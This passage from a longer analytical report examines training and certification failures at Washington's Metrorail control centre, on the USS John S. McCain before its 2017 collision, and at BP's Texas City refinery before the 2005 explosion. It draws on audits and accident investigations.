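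Testing controllers so leniently on the fans was especially risky. During a fatal smoke accident near L'Enfant Plaza station in 2015, controllers who had not been trained to configure the fans switched on some that pulled smoke into the station and over a train. Metrorail later told federal investigators that it had dealt with the problem, but in 2020 nearly all the controllers WMSC interviewed still considered their fan training inadequate. The control centre's director said that the fan guide was available at their desks, but all the controllers said it was not, and many had never seen it.

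Managers had also shortened some courses earlier in training, and classes had grown too large for every trainee to complete every exercise easily. On-the-job trainers got no guidance on what to teach or how. One remembered being told only to do it right, because the trainee would be a future partner. Managers then told newly certified controllers to ignore the procedures and checklists they had learned in class, so even those who passed honestly had qualified by showing they could work in a way their managers discouraged.

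Metrorail had already tried to remedy some of these problems. After federal inspectors found in 2015 that controllers did not know the railway well enough, it began sending them out with track crews. By 2020 many controllers spent their three days with the crews sitting in maintenance vehicles, and one described the time as a vacation. They stayed in the vehicles largely because nobody had given them the protective equipment they needed to go onto the tracks.

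WMATA (2020), the transit authority that runs Metrorail, conceded in its comments on the draft audit that the centre's culture had caused many of the gaps, and said a "foundational transformation" was needed. But according to WMSC, a senior vice-president responded to the draft by telling controllers not to talk to the commission and to resist its corrective actions. The official reply is therefore weak evidence of what managers were saying inside the control centre.

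### Valid on paper

WMSC's next relevant audit, in April 2022, dealt mainly with train operators and other staff outside the control centre. According to WMSC's 2025 report, the auditors found lapsed certificates among train operators and station managers, as FTA did in Boston two months later. Metrorail also had no written criteria for deciding when a student could do a safety-critical task, and no effective oversight of its instructors.

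Metrorail revised its recertification procedures under a plan that WMSC accepted as complete in February 2023. A year later, the commission found that Metrorail was listing train operators as certified, with in-date certificates, although their paperwork showed that they had not completed every required task. Metrorail was also not consistently retraining and retesting people who had failed an exam.

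This is harder to detect than a lapse. A clerk can find an expired certificate by comparing two dates, but here somebody had to open the file and compare the completed tasks with the rules. Three senior officers could have signed a Boston-style roster of these operators in good faith. Metrorail has since trained its certification officers, rewritten its instructions and built a tool that flags operators whose certification is missing or due soon. The tool doesn't check whether operators completed the required tasks, so finding those cases depends largely on the quality checks that Metrorail has also begun to report.

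### When the written and practical exams disagree

By the time of the 2025 audit, Metrorail had moved controller certification to its quality team and introduced new, randomly selected test scenarios. Moving certification removed the most obvious conflict of interest, because the people deciding whether a controller passed no longer had to fill shifts.

In 2024 Metrorail launched a training programme for controllers, with six weeks in the classroom followed by on-the-job training and a certification exam. People who taught the trainees or later managed them told auditors that six weeks was not enough, and that they had seen trainees reach the on-the-job stage without the basic knowledge they needed. Metrorail still called the programme a pilot, although three classes totalling about 24 people, or 39 per cent of the controllers it needed, had gone through it.

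The auditors found eight instances between June and November 2024 in which a student failed the final written exam but passed the practical one, and Metrorail certified them as a controller. The audit gives no individual marks. Sometimes both exams took place on the same day. A student can hardly have learned much in the hours between them, so the difference in results probably comes from the exams.

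The written exam may have asked for knowledge that controllers do not need, in which case Metrorail should change it. It may instead have covered situations that the practical exam left out, such as a rare emergency, in which case the student has a gap in knowledge. Or the practical exam may have been too easy, because candidates took it with a partner at the console who could have supplied what the student didn't know. Under Metrorail's rules, the student became a controller in every case, and nobody was required to find out which explanation was right.

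Letting the practical exam decide has some merit, because controlling trains is a practical job and some good controllers may be poor at written tests. The case would be stronger if the exam covered many situations and candidates took it alone, but WMSC describes it as limited. A sensible examiner might go through the failed questions with the student or set a second exercise without a partner. Either would take examiner time, and a short-staffed control centre would wait longer for a new controller.

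Metrorail disputed the finding, saying its method followed its own manual of performance standards. That may well be true, but the auditors objected to the standard itself, which lets someone fail half of the final assessment and still qualify. Metrorail also said it planned to update the certification process and analyse trends in trainees' results, which WMSC welcomed.

WMSC now requires assessments throughout the course, and anyone who fails one must have extra training before moving on. It also wants practical exams that resemble real conditions and vary enough that candidates cannot predict them. In March 2022 it had accepted Metrorail's new random scenarios as enough to prevent such predictability, so that change either did not last or did not go far enough.

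### How many controllers are enough

Metrorail had 46 controllers when the 2025 audit came out. Its own December 2020 assessment had found that it needed 61, and it had never reached that number. It had 50 in November 2022, 41 two months later and 51 in March 2024. This was still a clear improvement on 2020. Metrorail was running three training classes at once, preparing a second training room and hiring more people than it had vacancies for, to allow for departures.

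The auditors interviewed 36 frontline staff in the control centre. Twenty said they wanted to quit, and about three quarters of the controllers had a negative view of the centre's culture.

In early 2024 Metrorail proposed requiring 43 controllers, with a budget for up to 51. It already had about 51 that March, so it could have declared the shortage over without hiring anyone. WMSC rejected the proposal, which assumed that 10 per cent of controllers would leave each year, a lower rate than Metrorail's own records showed, and allowed too little time for breaks, holidays, training and report-writing. Desks would also routinely have had fewer than two controllers. The 2020 figure provides for three at each desk, which presumably leaves two when one takes a break.

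Metrorail had grounds for a new count because it had given power and fans to separate desks since the 2020 assessment. WMSC lets Metrorail prepare another assessment, but the requirement stays at 61 until the commission approves a different number. That seems a reasonable safeguard, because otherwise an employer short of staff could lower its estimate of how many people it needs.

The commission has since made an exception and agreed to let Metrorail run one desk, Operations 4, with a single controller, according to Citizen Portal's *WMSC audit names four findings, two recommendations*. The article is weak evidence because it is an AI-generated summary of a commission meeting, and it mentions neither the reasons nor any conditions. In 2020, Metrorail was planning Operations 4 as a fourth desk to take over part of the network in Virginia. The desk may be quiet enough for one person, but that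 person would work alone, like the station master at Larissa, and might have passed the practical exam with a partner at the console.

### Instructors whom nobody evaluates

The 2025 audit also covered the instructors who train Metrorail's train operators. New classroom instructors are supposed to take a course, then watch a colleague teach it and finally teach it themselves. Metrorail had no written procedure for this. It supplied records as evidence that it followed the process anyway, but they showed a trainee instructor taking one class and observing a different one. Someone trained this way might never see an experienced instructor teach the course they are about to take over. Metrorail also could not show that it had a defined way of evaluating new instructors' progress.

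On the railway, student operators may drive only with a qualified instructor present. Many of these are line platform instructors, whose job is much like that of on-the-job trainers elsewhere. By November 2024 Metrorail had a written process for selecting and training them, but training staff told the auditors that it had no procedure for judging how well the instructors taught. Staff who managed and trained new operators were concerned about the quality of the training.

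Metrorail had begun to review whether each instructor's students passed or failed their practical certification. Pass rates are useful but hard to interpret on their own, because an instructor may have had a weak group of students or a lenient examiner. Metrorail's certification of train operators had just proved unreliable. Somebody also needs to watch the instructors at work. In reply to the audit, Metrorail said it was rewriting its procedures for classroom instructors and finalising instructions for evaluating those on the line.

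These findings do not cover the people who train controllers. Metrorail produced new procedures for controllers' on-the-job training, and in April 2022 WMSC accepted that Metrorail had fixed that training. The complaints about unprepared trainees in the 2024 pilot suggest that, even with better procedures, on-the-job trainers had to make up for a short classroom course.

### Fixes that last and fixes that slip

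Metrorail has kept up some of its improvements. The auditors found in 2025 that it was following its fatigue policy for controllers, although it had 15 fewer controllers than it needed. Controllers now receive track-safety training and take part in regular emergency drills. Staff also answered the auditors' questions without signs of coaching, whereas in 2020 controllers said that managers tried to shape their statements to investigators.

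Other improvements have only partly lasted. In 2020 almost all the controllers interviewed said that managers routinely changed settings on their consoles remotely without telling them, which is dangerous because it misleads controllers about where trains will go. Metrorail banned the practice and set up monitoring, and WMSC closed the matter in March 2021. Records for the year to November 2024 contained only four instances, one during a test on a closed section of line and another during a worldwide computer outage. Metrorail could not explain the other two. The monitoring no longer worked, since Metrorail had not known about any of the four until WMSC asked.

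Closing a corrective action plan therefore doesn't guarantee that the problem will stay fixed, and many plans take years to close. On WMSC's list of August 2026, all the plans from the main 2025 findings on staffing and training were still open. The commission expected to close the plans on controller numbers and on training classroom instructors in March 2028, and the one on evaluating line platform instructors in December 2028. The plan on conflicting assessments was due to run until March 2029, nearly five years after the first of the eight cases. Plans usually include long periods of reporting, so Metrorail may change its exams well before the plan closes.

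The 2022 audit had already found that on-the-job instructors received too little direction. The corrective action plan to fix this was still open in WMSC's *Corrective Action Plan Tracker* (2025) but had disappeared from the list by August 2026, presumably because Metrorail had completed it. Another plan from the same audit requires Metrorail to teach operations staff the physical layout of the lines and yards, and to test them on it, before they work there. Metrorail tried out a course in 2024, but it did not achieve the desired results. In January 2026, WMSC's *Corrective Action Plan Tracker* (2026) still listed the plan's expected completion date as December 2026, but by August the date had moved to June 2027.

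## The USS John S. McCain and qualifiers who did not know the system

The people responsible for qualifying the crew of the USS John S. McCain, a US Navy destroyer based in Japan, did not know the steering system well enough to assess anyone else on it. Before dawn on 21 August 2017, near Singapore, a sailor accidentally transferred steering control to another station. The crew thought the steering had failed, and the ship turned into the path of the oil tanker Alnic MC. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48.

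The US Navy published its *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* about ten weeks after the McCain collision. The Navy was investigating itself, and it kept its other investigations of the accident confidential because it expected lawsuits. The main independent account is *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. PassageMaker, a boating magazine, reprinted the NTSB's findings.

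### How control moves between stations

On the McCain's bridge, the helmsman steers and the lee helmsman sets the speed. They sit side by side at one console, though a single sailor can do both jobs, as one was doing that morning. Their orders reach the rudders and propellers through a computer system with touch screens. Sailors at three other stations can take over the steering, including at aft steering, a backup station for emergencies. A sailor takes control through a drop-down menu.

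The computer-assisted modes guard against accidents by requiring watchstanders at two stations to act before control moves between them, whereas in backup manual mode any station can take control alone. Under the written guidance, a computer-assisted mode was the normal one. But backup manual was common on the McCain and similar ships, according to Soule's *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, a blog post that summarises both official reports. The captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, told the NTSB that he thought backup manual gave a more direct link between the console and the steering, and that other captains preferred it too. He had ordered it at 04:36 that morning.

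The ship has two propeller shafts, each with its own throttle. When the throttles are "ganged", one movement changes both. Otherwise the sailor has to set each one separately.

The sailors at the console were steering the ship themselves, so they were operating the system more than supervising it. But like someone supervising it, they needed to know what the computer was doing and, above all, which station had control.

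### Three minutes in the Singapore Strait

At about 05:19 the McCain was approaching one of the world's busiest shipping lanes at nearly 20 knots. The captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to hold the course while also adjusting the throttles, so he ordered the helmsman to keep steering and a second sailor to take over the throttles. According to the US Navy, nobody had discussed this change beforehand.

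At 05:20:39 control of the steering also shifted to the lee helm station. The lee helmsman and the boatswain's mate of the watch both told investigators that they had been transferring the throttles. It is still unclear which of them transferred the steering.

The transfer returned the rudders to the centre. The helmsman had been holding a few degrees of right rudder against the current, so the ship began to swing left. His wheel had no effect because the sailor next to him now had control of the steering. He reported that he had lost steering, although it worked throughout.

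The first step in the emergency procedure was to press an override button on the console. The NTSB concluded that this would have restored the crew's control and probably prevented the collision. But Soule reports that the helmsman thought the button would send control to aft steering. The officer of the deck, who was in charge of the ship's safe navigation, skipped the step because she believed the system was already in backup manual mode, but the accidental transfer had also switched it to a computer-assisted mode.

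The captain then ordered the ship to slow down. The throttles were not ganged, and the lee helmsman slowed only the left propeller. The right one kept its speed for another 68 seconds, which turned the ship further left. Displays visible from almost anywhere on the bridge showed the difference, but nobody noticed it. A sailor in aft steering took control without first checking the rudder order on his console. The order was set to 33 degrees left, which worsened the turn just before the collision.

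The crew regained proper control about three minutes after the helmsman's report, too late to prevent the collision at about 05:24. The tanker's crew had seen the destroyer turn but presumed it would pass safely ahead, according to Singapore's official report, the Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018).

Each of these mistakes was small. A crew that understood the console could have corrected the first within seconds by looking at the neighbouring station's screen or pressing the button. The McCain's crew instead responded to a failure that had not happened, and their attempts to recover made the turn worse.

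### What a signature on the card meant

To qualify for a watch station, a sailor works through a standard list of tasks, which the Navy calls PQS. The sailor demonstrates each task to someone already qualified, who certifies it. The captain then signs the sailor's qualification card. As written, this process is much like the FAA's for controllers.

However, ships could adapt the list, and the McCain's version did not require sailors to show that they could transfer steering or engine control between stations. A sailor could honestly complete every item and still be unable to make the transfer the captain ordered at 05:19.

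A knowledgeable trainer might have taught watchstanders how to transfer steering between consoles anyway. But the US Navy found that the people assigned to ensure that watchstanders were trained did not know enough to keep the qualification programme rigorous. The most senior officer responsible for the training standards lacked a general understanding of the transfer procedure. Several watchstanders on the bridge also lacked basic knowledge of the steering system, particularly of how to transfer control between stations.

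At Larissa, the on-the-job trainers knew the work but had no formal say in whether a trainee passed. On the McCain, sailors could certify others once they were qualified, but they could teach only what they knew. A gap in one sailor's knowledge might therefore spread through the crew while all the cards remained complete. A check of the cards, like the roster checks in Boston, would not have found the gap.

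The trainers had little opportunity to learn the system themselves. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reports that the chief petty officer responsible for teaching sailors to use it had received less than an hour of instruction. The ship's written procedures lacked instructions for shifting steering from one bridge station to another. The technical manual did not cover how to gang the throttles or what the "ganged" indicator meant. Some actions unganged the throttles automatically, but the operating guidance contained no warning about this. Even a diligent trainer who read all these documents would have had to work out much of the system by experiment.

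### Borrowed sailors and new ones

Several of the sailors who had control of the steering that morning were on loan from the USS Antietam, a cruiser that had run aground in Tokyo Bay in January. Navy Times' *Sailors driving the McCain were not qualified to be on watch* (2017) explains that they had come to gain experience while their own ship was under repair, so the loan is not clear evidence that the McCain was short of people. It was a reasonable way to keep sailors in practice, provided somebody taught them the differences between the two ships.

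The differences were significant, and the Navy judged the training inadequate for them. The boatswain's mate of the watch came from the Antietam, which did not have the same computerised bridge system. He arrived on 21 May, and the captain signed his qualification card the same day. The McCain did not leave port until 26 May, so the sailor had not used its bridge equipment at sea when the captain signed the card. The captain presumably relied on the sailor's work on the Antietam, which would have been good evidence of seamanship but not of his ability to use an unfamiliar console.

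The lee helmsman, also from the Antietam, joined on the day the ship sailed and qualified about a month later. By the time of the collision he had been aboard for nearly three months and had probably done a lot of routine steering, but that does not involve moving control between stations in heavy traffic. The FAA treats the equivalent of his change of ship more cautiously, by putting certified controllers who change facilities back into training.

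The ship's own crew was inexperienced too. The helmsman had enlisted in February and qualified seven weeks before the collision. The officer of the deck had qualified three weeks before it, and the conning officer, who gives the steering orders, had become an officer only in June. Neither officer had attended the navigation briefing the afternoon before the collision.

The ship had a more experienced team on board for entering port, with extra staff qualified in navigation and ship handling. The captain planned to call it at 06:00, although three of his officers had recommended doing so earlier. The US Navy judged that a collision would have been unlikely if he had taken their advice. Separate sailors would then already have been handling the steering and throttles, under an officer whose job was to check that they carried out orders correctly (The Diplomat, 2017), so nobody would have needed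 to split the controls in traffic.

The sailors held the qualification but lacked the competence it was supposed to show. Soule lists when the helmsman and lee helmsman qualified and says that the captain signed the borrowed sailors' cards, so the Navy Times headline that the sailors were not qualified is misleading. The Navy's Comprehensive Review of its surface fleet found this problem in all four serious accidents in the region that year. The same article in Air Force Times quotes the review's conclusion that qualification "did not translate to proficiency to safely execute the mission".

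### Ships without current certifications

The Navy also certifies whole crews in areas such as seamanship and air warfare, whereas the certificates that had lapsed in Boston were for individuals. In *Navy Readiness*, testimony to the Senate on behalf of GAO, Pendleton (2017) reported that 37 per cent of the certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired by June 2017, up from 7 per cent in January 2015. More than two-thirds of the expired certifications had been out of date for at least five months, so few of these were brief paperwork delays.

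CNN (2017) obtained a GAO analysis showing that eight of the 11 destroyers and cruisers in Japan had expired certifications in seamanship, air warfare and undersea warfare. The McCain lacked six of its ten certifications, according to The Maritime Executive's *USS Fitzgerald, McCain Lacked Training Certifications* (2017). The Fitzgerald, another destroyer based in Japan, lacked all ten. Seven of its sailors died when it collided with a container ship in June 2017. The Navy objected to GAO's findings.

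The expired certifications are better evidence of pressure on the fleet than of what caused this collision. Air warfare training is irrelevant to operating a steering console. Even a current seamanship certification might not have helped, because the ship's own qualification list omitted the transfer of control and a fleet assessor could have missed it too. The NTSB thought the crew's performance raised questions about the Navy's assessment and certification processes, but Soule complains that it did not specify them.

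The pressure came mainly from the schedule. The Navy had 277 ships in 2017, down from 333 in 1998, but still kept about 100 deployed overseas. Cruisers and destroyers based in the United States were scheduled to spend 26 per cent of their time training. Those based in Japan had no scheduled training time, because two-thirds of their schedule was for deployment and the rest was for maintenance. Their crews trained while under way or in the short gaps between voyages, a practice Navy personnel called "train on the margins". Unlike the controllers in Washington, who could leave their desks for a class, a crew at sea has to practise on the ship it is sailing.

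Ships sailed with expired certifications. The reason most often given for letting certifications expire was the operational schedule, according to TMJ4's *Concerns raised over safety of US Navy's Pacific fleet*. The Navy's need for ships at sea thus both caused the lapses and discouraged it from acting on them. Testimony at an earlier House hearing also pointed to a growing number of maintenance waivers, USNI News' *Readiness of U.S. Ships in Japan Focus of USS John S. McCain* (2017) reports. A waiver can be sensible when a ship is urgently needed, but when more than a third of certifications have expired, sailing without them has become the normal way to run the fleet.

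Crews were also smaller because the Navy had cut them in the early 2000s to save money, without analysis to support the cuts. It later reversed some of them. Pendleton gives figures suggesting that the cuts did not save money overall. Personnel costs for an average destroyer fell by about $0.6 million a year, while maintenance costs rose by $9.3 million. GAO attributed much of the increase to ships being in poorer condition because they had fewer sailors to look after them.

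A 2014 Navy study found that sailors were on duty for 108 hours a week, compared with the 81 the Navy allowed for. That left about eight and a half hours a day for sleep, meals and everything else. The study did not measure the McCain in 2017, but the 14 people on watch on its bridge had averaged about five hours of rest in the previous 24 hours. The NTSB found that they were acutely fatigued, particularly the lee helmsman, and that this affected their response.

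Fatigue and poor training are hard to separate here, because a tired novice has to work out which station has control, while an equally tired expert may press the right button from habit. Long hours also leave less time to learn. But fatigue cannot explain what the sailors believed about the override button, since rest would not have taught the helmsman what the button did.

### Bad training or a bad screen

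ProPublica argues that the navigation system played a critical role in the collision, even though it had not technically malfunctioned. Investigators were learning this while the Navy was prosecuting the captain and the chief petty officer. Much supports ProPublica's argument. Two sailors who meant to move the throttles moved the steering instead. The system let the throttles become unganged and did not make the change obvious enough for a busy bridge team to notice. Backup manual mode was also popular on other destroyers, which suggests that their captains were uneasy about using the system in the normal way.

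The US Navy named three causes: the crew lost track of the situation after making mistakes with the controls, it broke the international rules for avoiding collisions, and the watchstanders did not know the steering and propulsion systems well enough. The Navy regarded the captain's responsibility as absolute but accepted that no single person was fully to blame. It described how the stations exchanged control but did not list the design as a cause. Naval Today's *‘Sudden turn’ of USS John S McCain caused fatal collision* reports that Singapore's investigators also thought the crew probably lacked knowledge of the steering system because of inadequate training and familiarisation.

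The NTSB found that the probable cause of the collision was the Navy's lack of effective oversight of the ship, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. The use of backup manual mode and the crew's failure to follow the emergency procedure also contributed. The board found that the touch-screen design made the errors more likely, but did not include the design in its statement of probable cause.

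The NTSB's account is more convincing than the Navy's because it explains why the crew knew so little. Telling sailors to learn a procedure does little good when the manuals leave it out and the trainers don't know it. The design probably explains the first mistake better than the training does, since even a well-trained sailor can select the wrong item on a screen. Training explains more of the next three minutes, because a helmsman who knew that another station could take the steering would have had an obvious reason to check whether one had.

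A confusing system also needs more training than a clear one. When the Navy put touch screens on its destroyers, it gave sailors more to learn, but it had not given the trainers on the McCain the time or documents to teach it. Before the collision, the Navy had neither improved the controls so that sailors had less to learn nor improved the training.

### What the Navy changed

The Navy ordered an operational pause for all its fleets and began the Comprehensive Review, which recommended nearly 60 changes. During the review, it issued interim orders for commanders to check their teams' basic skills in tracking and avoiding other ships, and to take account of fatigue on every watch. The orders, reproduced in USNI News' *Document* (2017), include the reminder that "can-do does not mean must-do". This is good advice, but a captain who follows it may have to tell a superior that a ship cannot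 sail.

The review recognised that the problem went beyond individual captains. In a later statement on implementing the review, the US Navy quoted its finding that operational pressure had led those in command to "rationalize declining standards" over a sustained period. Admitting this is useful, but relieving the pressure would require a less demanding schedule or more ships and crews.

GAO had reason to doubt promises about the schedule. In 2015 it recommended a sustainable schedule for ships based overseas, and the Department of Defense reported that year that it had developed revised schedules. But in August 2017, the month of the collision, officials said the schedules for cruisers and destroyers in Japan were still under review and not in use. By that September the department had generally agreed with 14 GAO recommendations on readiness but had carried out one. The outstanding recommendations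 included reassessing the standard working week and the number of sailors each ship needed.

The Navy acted against individuals sooner. It had charged Sanchez with homicide, and in May 2018 he pleaded guilty to negligence, which effectively ended his career. It also charged the chief petty officer with dereliction of duty. Punishing a trainer who had barely been taught the system may encourage others to refuse such a role, but it does not teach them the system. In *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*, the NTSB instead recommended better training standards for watchstanders and measures to ensure that they get enough rest.

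Professional Mariner reports that in August 2019 the Navy announced it would replace the touch-screen controls on its destroyers with mechanical ones, starting in summer 2020. Mechanical controls should be easier to understand at a glance. But the Navy cannot convert every destroyer at once, so for some years sailors who move between ships may again find controls that differ from those they qualified on. Someone who knows both systems will need to teach them the differences before a captain signs their qualification card.

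## The Texas City refinery explosion and cuts to operator training

By March 2005, BP had cut the central training staff at its oil refinery in Texas City, near Houston, by more than two-thirds. On 23 March, an operator there was starting up part of the plant after a month of maintenance when a tower overfilled with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

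The fullest account is the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). The Board, a federal body that investigates chemical accidents, conducted 370 interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, including BP's emails and budget plans. Its evidence on why the training declined is therefore much better than that from Larissa, where investigators could not find a syllabus for the practical training.

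### What the board operator could see

A board operator runs process units from a control room, using a computer system that displays flows, pressures and liquid levels. The system makes many routine adjustments itself. For example, a valve set to "automatic" opens and closes to keep the level in a tower steady. The board operator watches the readings, responds to alarms and takes manual control when necessary, while outside operators work on the equipment. Starting a unit requires much more manual control than running it. Amoco, which owned the refinery until it merged with BP, calculated in 1996 that incidents were ten times more likely during start-ups than in normal operation.

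The isomerisation unit, which was starting up that morning, included a 170-foot tower that separated light liquid from heavy. Its level transmitter measured only a five-foot span near the bottom. During the night an operator had filled the tower until the transmitter read 99 per cent. One high-level alarm sounded, but a second, independent alarm failed, and nobody noticed the failure. The sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had been too dirty to use for years.

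The operator who filled the tower left before the day shift arrived, and he had written little in the logbook about what he had done. After a muddled exchange about which storage tanks were full, the day board operator believed he should not send heavy liquid to storage, so he closed the tower's outlet valve. Feed started flowing again at 09:51. For the next three hours liquid entered the tower, but little or none left it.

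The transmitter was wrongly calibrated and showed the level slowly falling, which the operator expected as the tower warmed up. The second alarm did not sound, which seemed to confirm the reading. At 13:04 the screen showed about eight feet of liquid, but the real level was 158 feet. When the pressure rose, the crew thought the bottom of the tower was overheating, so they vented the tower and turned down the furnace.

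The board operator was also worried that no heavy liquid was leaving the tower, and he began to open the outlet valve at 12:42. When hot liquid eventually flowed out, it passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the incoming feed, which made the tower's contents expand faster. At 13:14 liquid spilled over the top. Relief valves sent it to an old drum with a stack open to the air, and it shot out of the stack. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour six minutes later.

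The screens did contain one strong clue. At 10:10 they showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving. The second figure was false, but even if it had been correct, the tower would have been gaining nearly 28,000 gallons an hour, enough to raise the level by the transmitter's entire five-foot span in about ten minutes. Some liquid could have gone into pipes and other equipment, as the operator supposed, but they could hardly have held three hours' worth.

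A material balance compares what flows in with what flows out. The control system did not calculate one and showed the two flows on separate screens. BP's training did not teach operators why the calculation mattered, and the start-up procedure did not explain how to do it.

### Fewer trainers and more computer lessons

Between 1998 and 2004, BP cut the training department's budget for all its South Houston operations from $2.8 million to $1.4 million, and the department's staff fell from 28 to eight. The refinery received about 60 per cent of the total, which implies that its share of the staff fell from roughly 17 people to five, on a site with some 1,800 BP employees. Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*, which covers the Board's interim findings, instead gives a starting point of 30 staff in 1997.

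To make up for the missing trainers, BP moved lessons on policies, procedures and process units to computers. The head of the department told investigators that "it was a business decision to minimize costs".

Training coordinators in the individual units might have filled the gap, but the coordinator for the isomerisation unit and its two neighbours spent only about 5 per cent of his time on training. He also stood in for the superintendent, arranged rosters, helped with maintenance projects and covered another supervisor's shifts. Supervisors at the Boston control centre who were supposed to train dispatchers had the same problem. In 2003 and 2004 the refinery's training budget covered only initial training and legally required refreshers, leaving nothing to improve existing operators' skills.

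### What the computer could not test

The computer lessons mostly taught facts, such as which alarm belonged to which piece of equipment. A computer can teach and test such facts cheaply and record who has finished. But, as with a written exam for air traffic controllers, a good score is weak evidence that someone can cope when a start-up goes wrong. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former secretary of state, later reviewed BP's US refineries and found that the computer-based training often lacked rigour and could not adequately assess a worker's overall knowledge and skill.

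Neither the training materials nor the procedure gave the level at which the second alarm should sound, so operators could not easily tell that its silence during the night was a fault.

A test of readiness would have to give the operator contradictory readings while they are also busy with other work. A good operator might compare the flows, start to doubt the transmitter and stop the feed, and an assessor would learn a lot from how long this took. A multiple-choice question about tower levels gives away the most difficult part, which is realising that the level is the problem.

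Operators did not get this practice from the rest of their training either. Trainees learned about start-ups on the job only if one happened while they were there, and the unit had 19 in five years. BP expected operators to spend five hours a year reviewing start-up and shutdown procedures. Its two-day troubleshooting course for board operators did not cover the consequences of overfilling a tower.

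Managers also knew little about how competent their operators were. An internal audit in 2004 found that only a quarter of the isomerisation unit's operators had annual performance appraisals, although the records of the person responsible for the appraisals showed that all of them did.

Unlike the station master at Larissa, who was a novice, the day board operator had six years' experience on the board and had taken part in four start-ups in the previous five years. But he could not recall a start-up in which the tower level was as low as the 50 per cent that the procedure required. He had learned from experience to regard a very full tower as normal and safe, and more experience of the same kind would have reinforced the mistake.

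### The simulators BP did not buy

On a simulator, the operator could have overfilled a tower without hurting anyone. BP used simulators successfully at its Cherry Point refinery and at the chemical plant next door to Texas City. US nuclear operators must pass an examination on a simulator before they get a licence.

The refinery's training department had been asking for simulators since 2000. In 2001, a safety review of plans to give the board operator a third unit recommended either a simulator or an effective programme of "gun drills", in which a crew talks through how it would handle an emergency. In February 2003, investigators of an incident elsewhere in the refinery recommended considering simulators for all board operators. According to the head of the training department, managers always objected to the initial cost and to the people and money needed to keep a simulator up to date.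 A year after the explosion, the department head wrote in an email that BP could have bought several simulators for every unit for what the accident would cost.

That comparison is a little unfair to managers who had to weigh a definite expense against an accident that might never happen. But they did not run a programme of gun drills either, which would have been cheap because a drill needs little more than an hour or two of an experienced person's time. The paperwork for the 2001 review recorded that such a programme existed, but internal audits in 2003 and 2004 found no evidence of one. The board operator's training records list a single drill, in May 2004. The price of simulators therefore cannot be the whole explanation for the lack of training.

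A simulator is also only as useful as its scenarios, and BP's operating limits for this tower did not include a maximum level. BP could have based an overfilling scenario on earlier incidents, though. In 1994, another tower in the same unit had overfilled for hours while a faulty transmitter misled the crew. A similar failure led to an explosion at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery in Wales that year, and the British safety regulator published the lessons in 1997.

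### One operator for three units

Until 1999 the isomerisation unit and a neighbouring unit each had a board operator. That year BP merged the two posts to cut costs. In 2003 it added a third unit to the merged post, according to Process Engineering's *Cost cutting BP bosses blamed for Texas City disaster*. BP estimated that running all three units in steady conditions took about ten and a half hours of a 12-hour shift. That left about an hour and a half for anything unusual, such as a start-up, which takes much longer.

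Safety reviews in 1999 and 2001 recommended a second board operator for start-ups, but the procedure required one only at certain stages. Five months before the explosion, an experienced supervisor told managers that the three units needed two operators, particularly when something went wrong.

On the day of the explosion, the supervisor who knew the unit left at 10:47 because of a family emergency. The other supervisor had almost no experience with it and was busy elsewhere. Two technicians who could have helped were working on another unit, and the lead operator was managing contractors and training two newcomers.

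A second operator might well have questioned the readings. It is less clear that the board operator was too busy to notice the problem, since the Board found that phone calls and a safety meeting in the control room were unlikely to have distracted him. Fatigue may have mattered more. He had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row and slept five to six hours a night, which the Board concluded had probably impaired his judgement.

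### Who made the cuts, and what they knew

In 1999 BP's chief executive set a target for business units to cut their cash costs by at least 25 per cent from 1998 levels by 2001. The head of refining told managers to treat it as a directive. Texas City's managers listed ways to meet it, including closing the central training organisation, limiting board operators' off-shift training and suspending all training that the law did not require. The manager of another BP refinery thought the target unsafe and refused to implement it fully. Texas City's managers therefore had some choice, although few managers would want to defy a new owner.

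In October 2002 the vice-president for refining said the business was in "crisis mode", and the manager of the western half of the refinery banned new training courses while insisting that safety should not suffer. In late 2004, a year when the refinery made over $1 billion in profit, refining executives proposed cutting the 2005 budget by another 25 per cent. The site's leader recovered less than half of that amount.

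Executives had plenty of warning that training was poor. A 2002 study, which BP shared with executives in London, recommended improving the competence of operators and supervisors. External auditors wrote in 2003 that training in most areas was "not up to the challenge" of what BP expected, and the refinery had not dealt with their recommendation when the explosion happened. BP's internal investigators partly blamed a lack of training for a September 2004 accident that killed two workers, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fox News (2005). BP produced the investigators' document in court on the day of the explosion.

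In January 2005 the consultancy Telos, which had surveyed 1,080 employees, reported that the quantity and quality of training were inadequate. Refinery managers presented its findings to two senior refining executives in February. On 15 March, eight days before the explosion, the site's safety plan listed the competence of operators and supervisors among its main risks. The plan also warned that someone was likely to be killed at the refinery within 12 to 18 months.

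These people cared about safety, but they judged it mainly by the number of personal injuries, which was falling. The site's bonus scheme weighted cost at 50 per cent and safety at 10 per cent, and in 2003 and 2004 it measured safety only by the injury rate. Reducing operator training saves money immediately and may have no effect on injuries such as falls and cuts. Executives considered intervening further at Texas City but did not, because injury rates had improved.

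### Broken procedures or normal practice

BP's first account stressed what the operators did wrong. The company's interim report of May 2005 named four critical factors without which the accident would not have happened (Oil & Gas Journal, *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion*, 2006). BP maintained that following the procedures would have prevented the accident, and this is probably true. The start-up procedure required an outlet valve to be on automatic and a transmitter to read half full, and the crew met neither requirement. BP's final report in December 2005 also identified underlying causes in the company's systems, which brought its position somewhat closer to the Board's.

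The best evidence for deciding between the two accounts comes from the refinery's computers, which had recorded all 19 start-ups since April 2000. In 15 of them, including the last, the level rose beyond the transmitter's range. The high-level alarm was active for more than 50 hours in total. Level and pressure both stayed within their limits in only one start-up. BP had investigated none of the 18 start-ups before the last, and engineers and supervisors said they did not know about the deviations.

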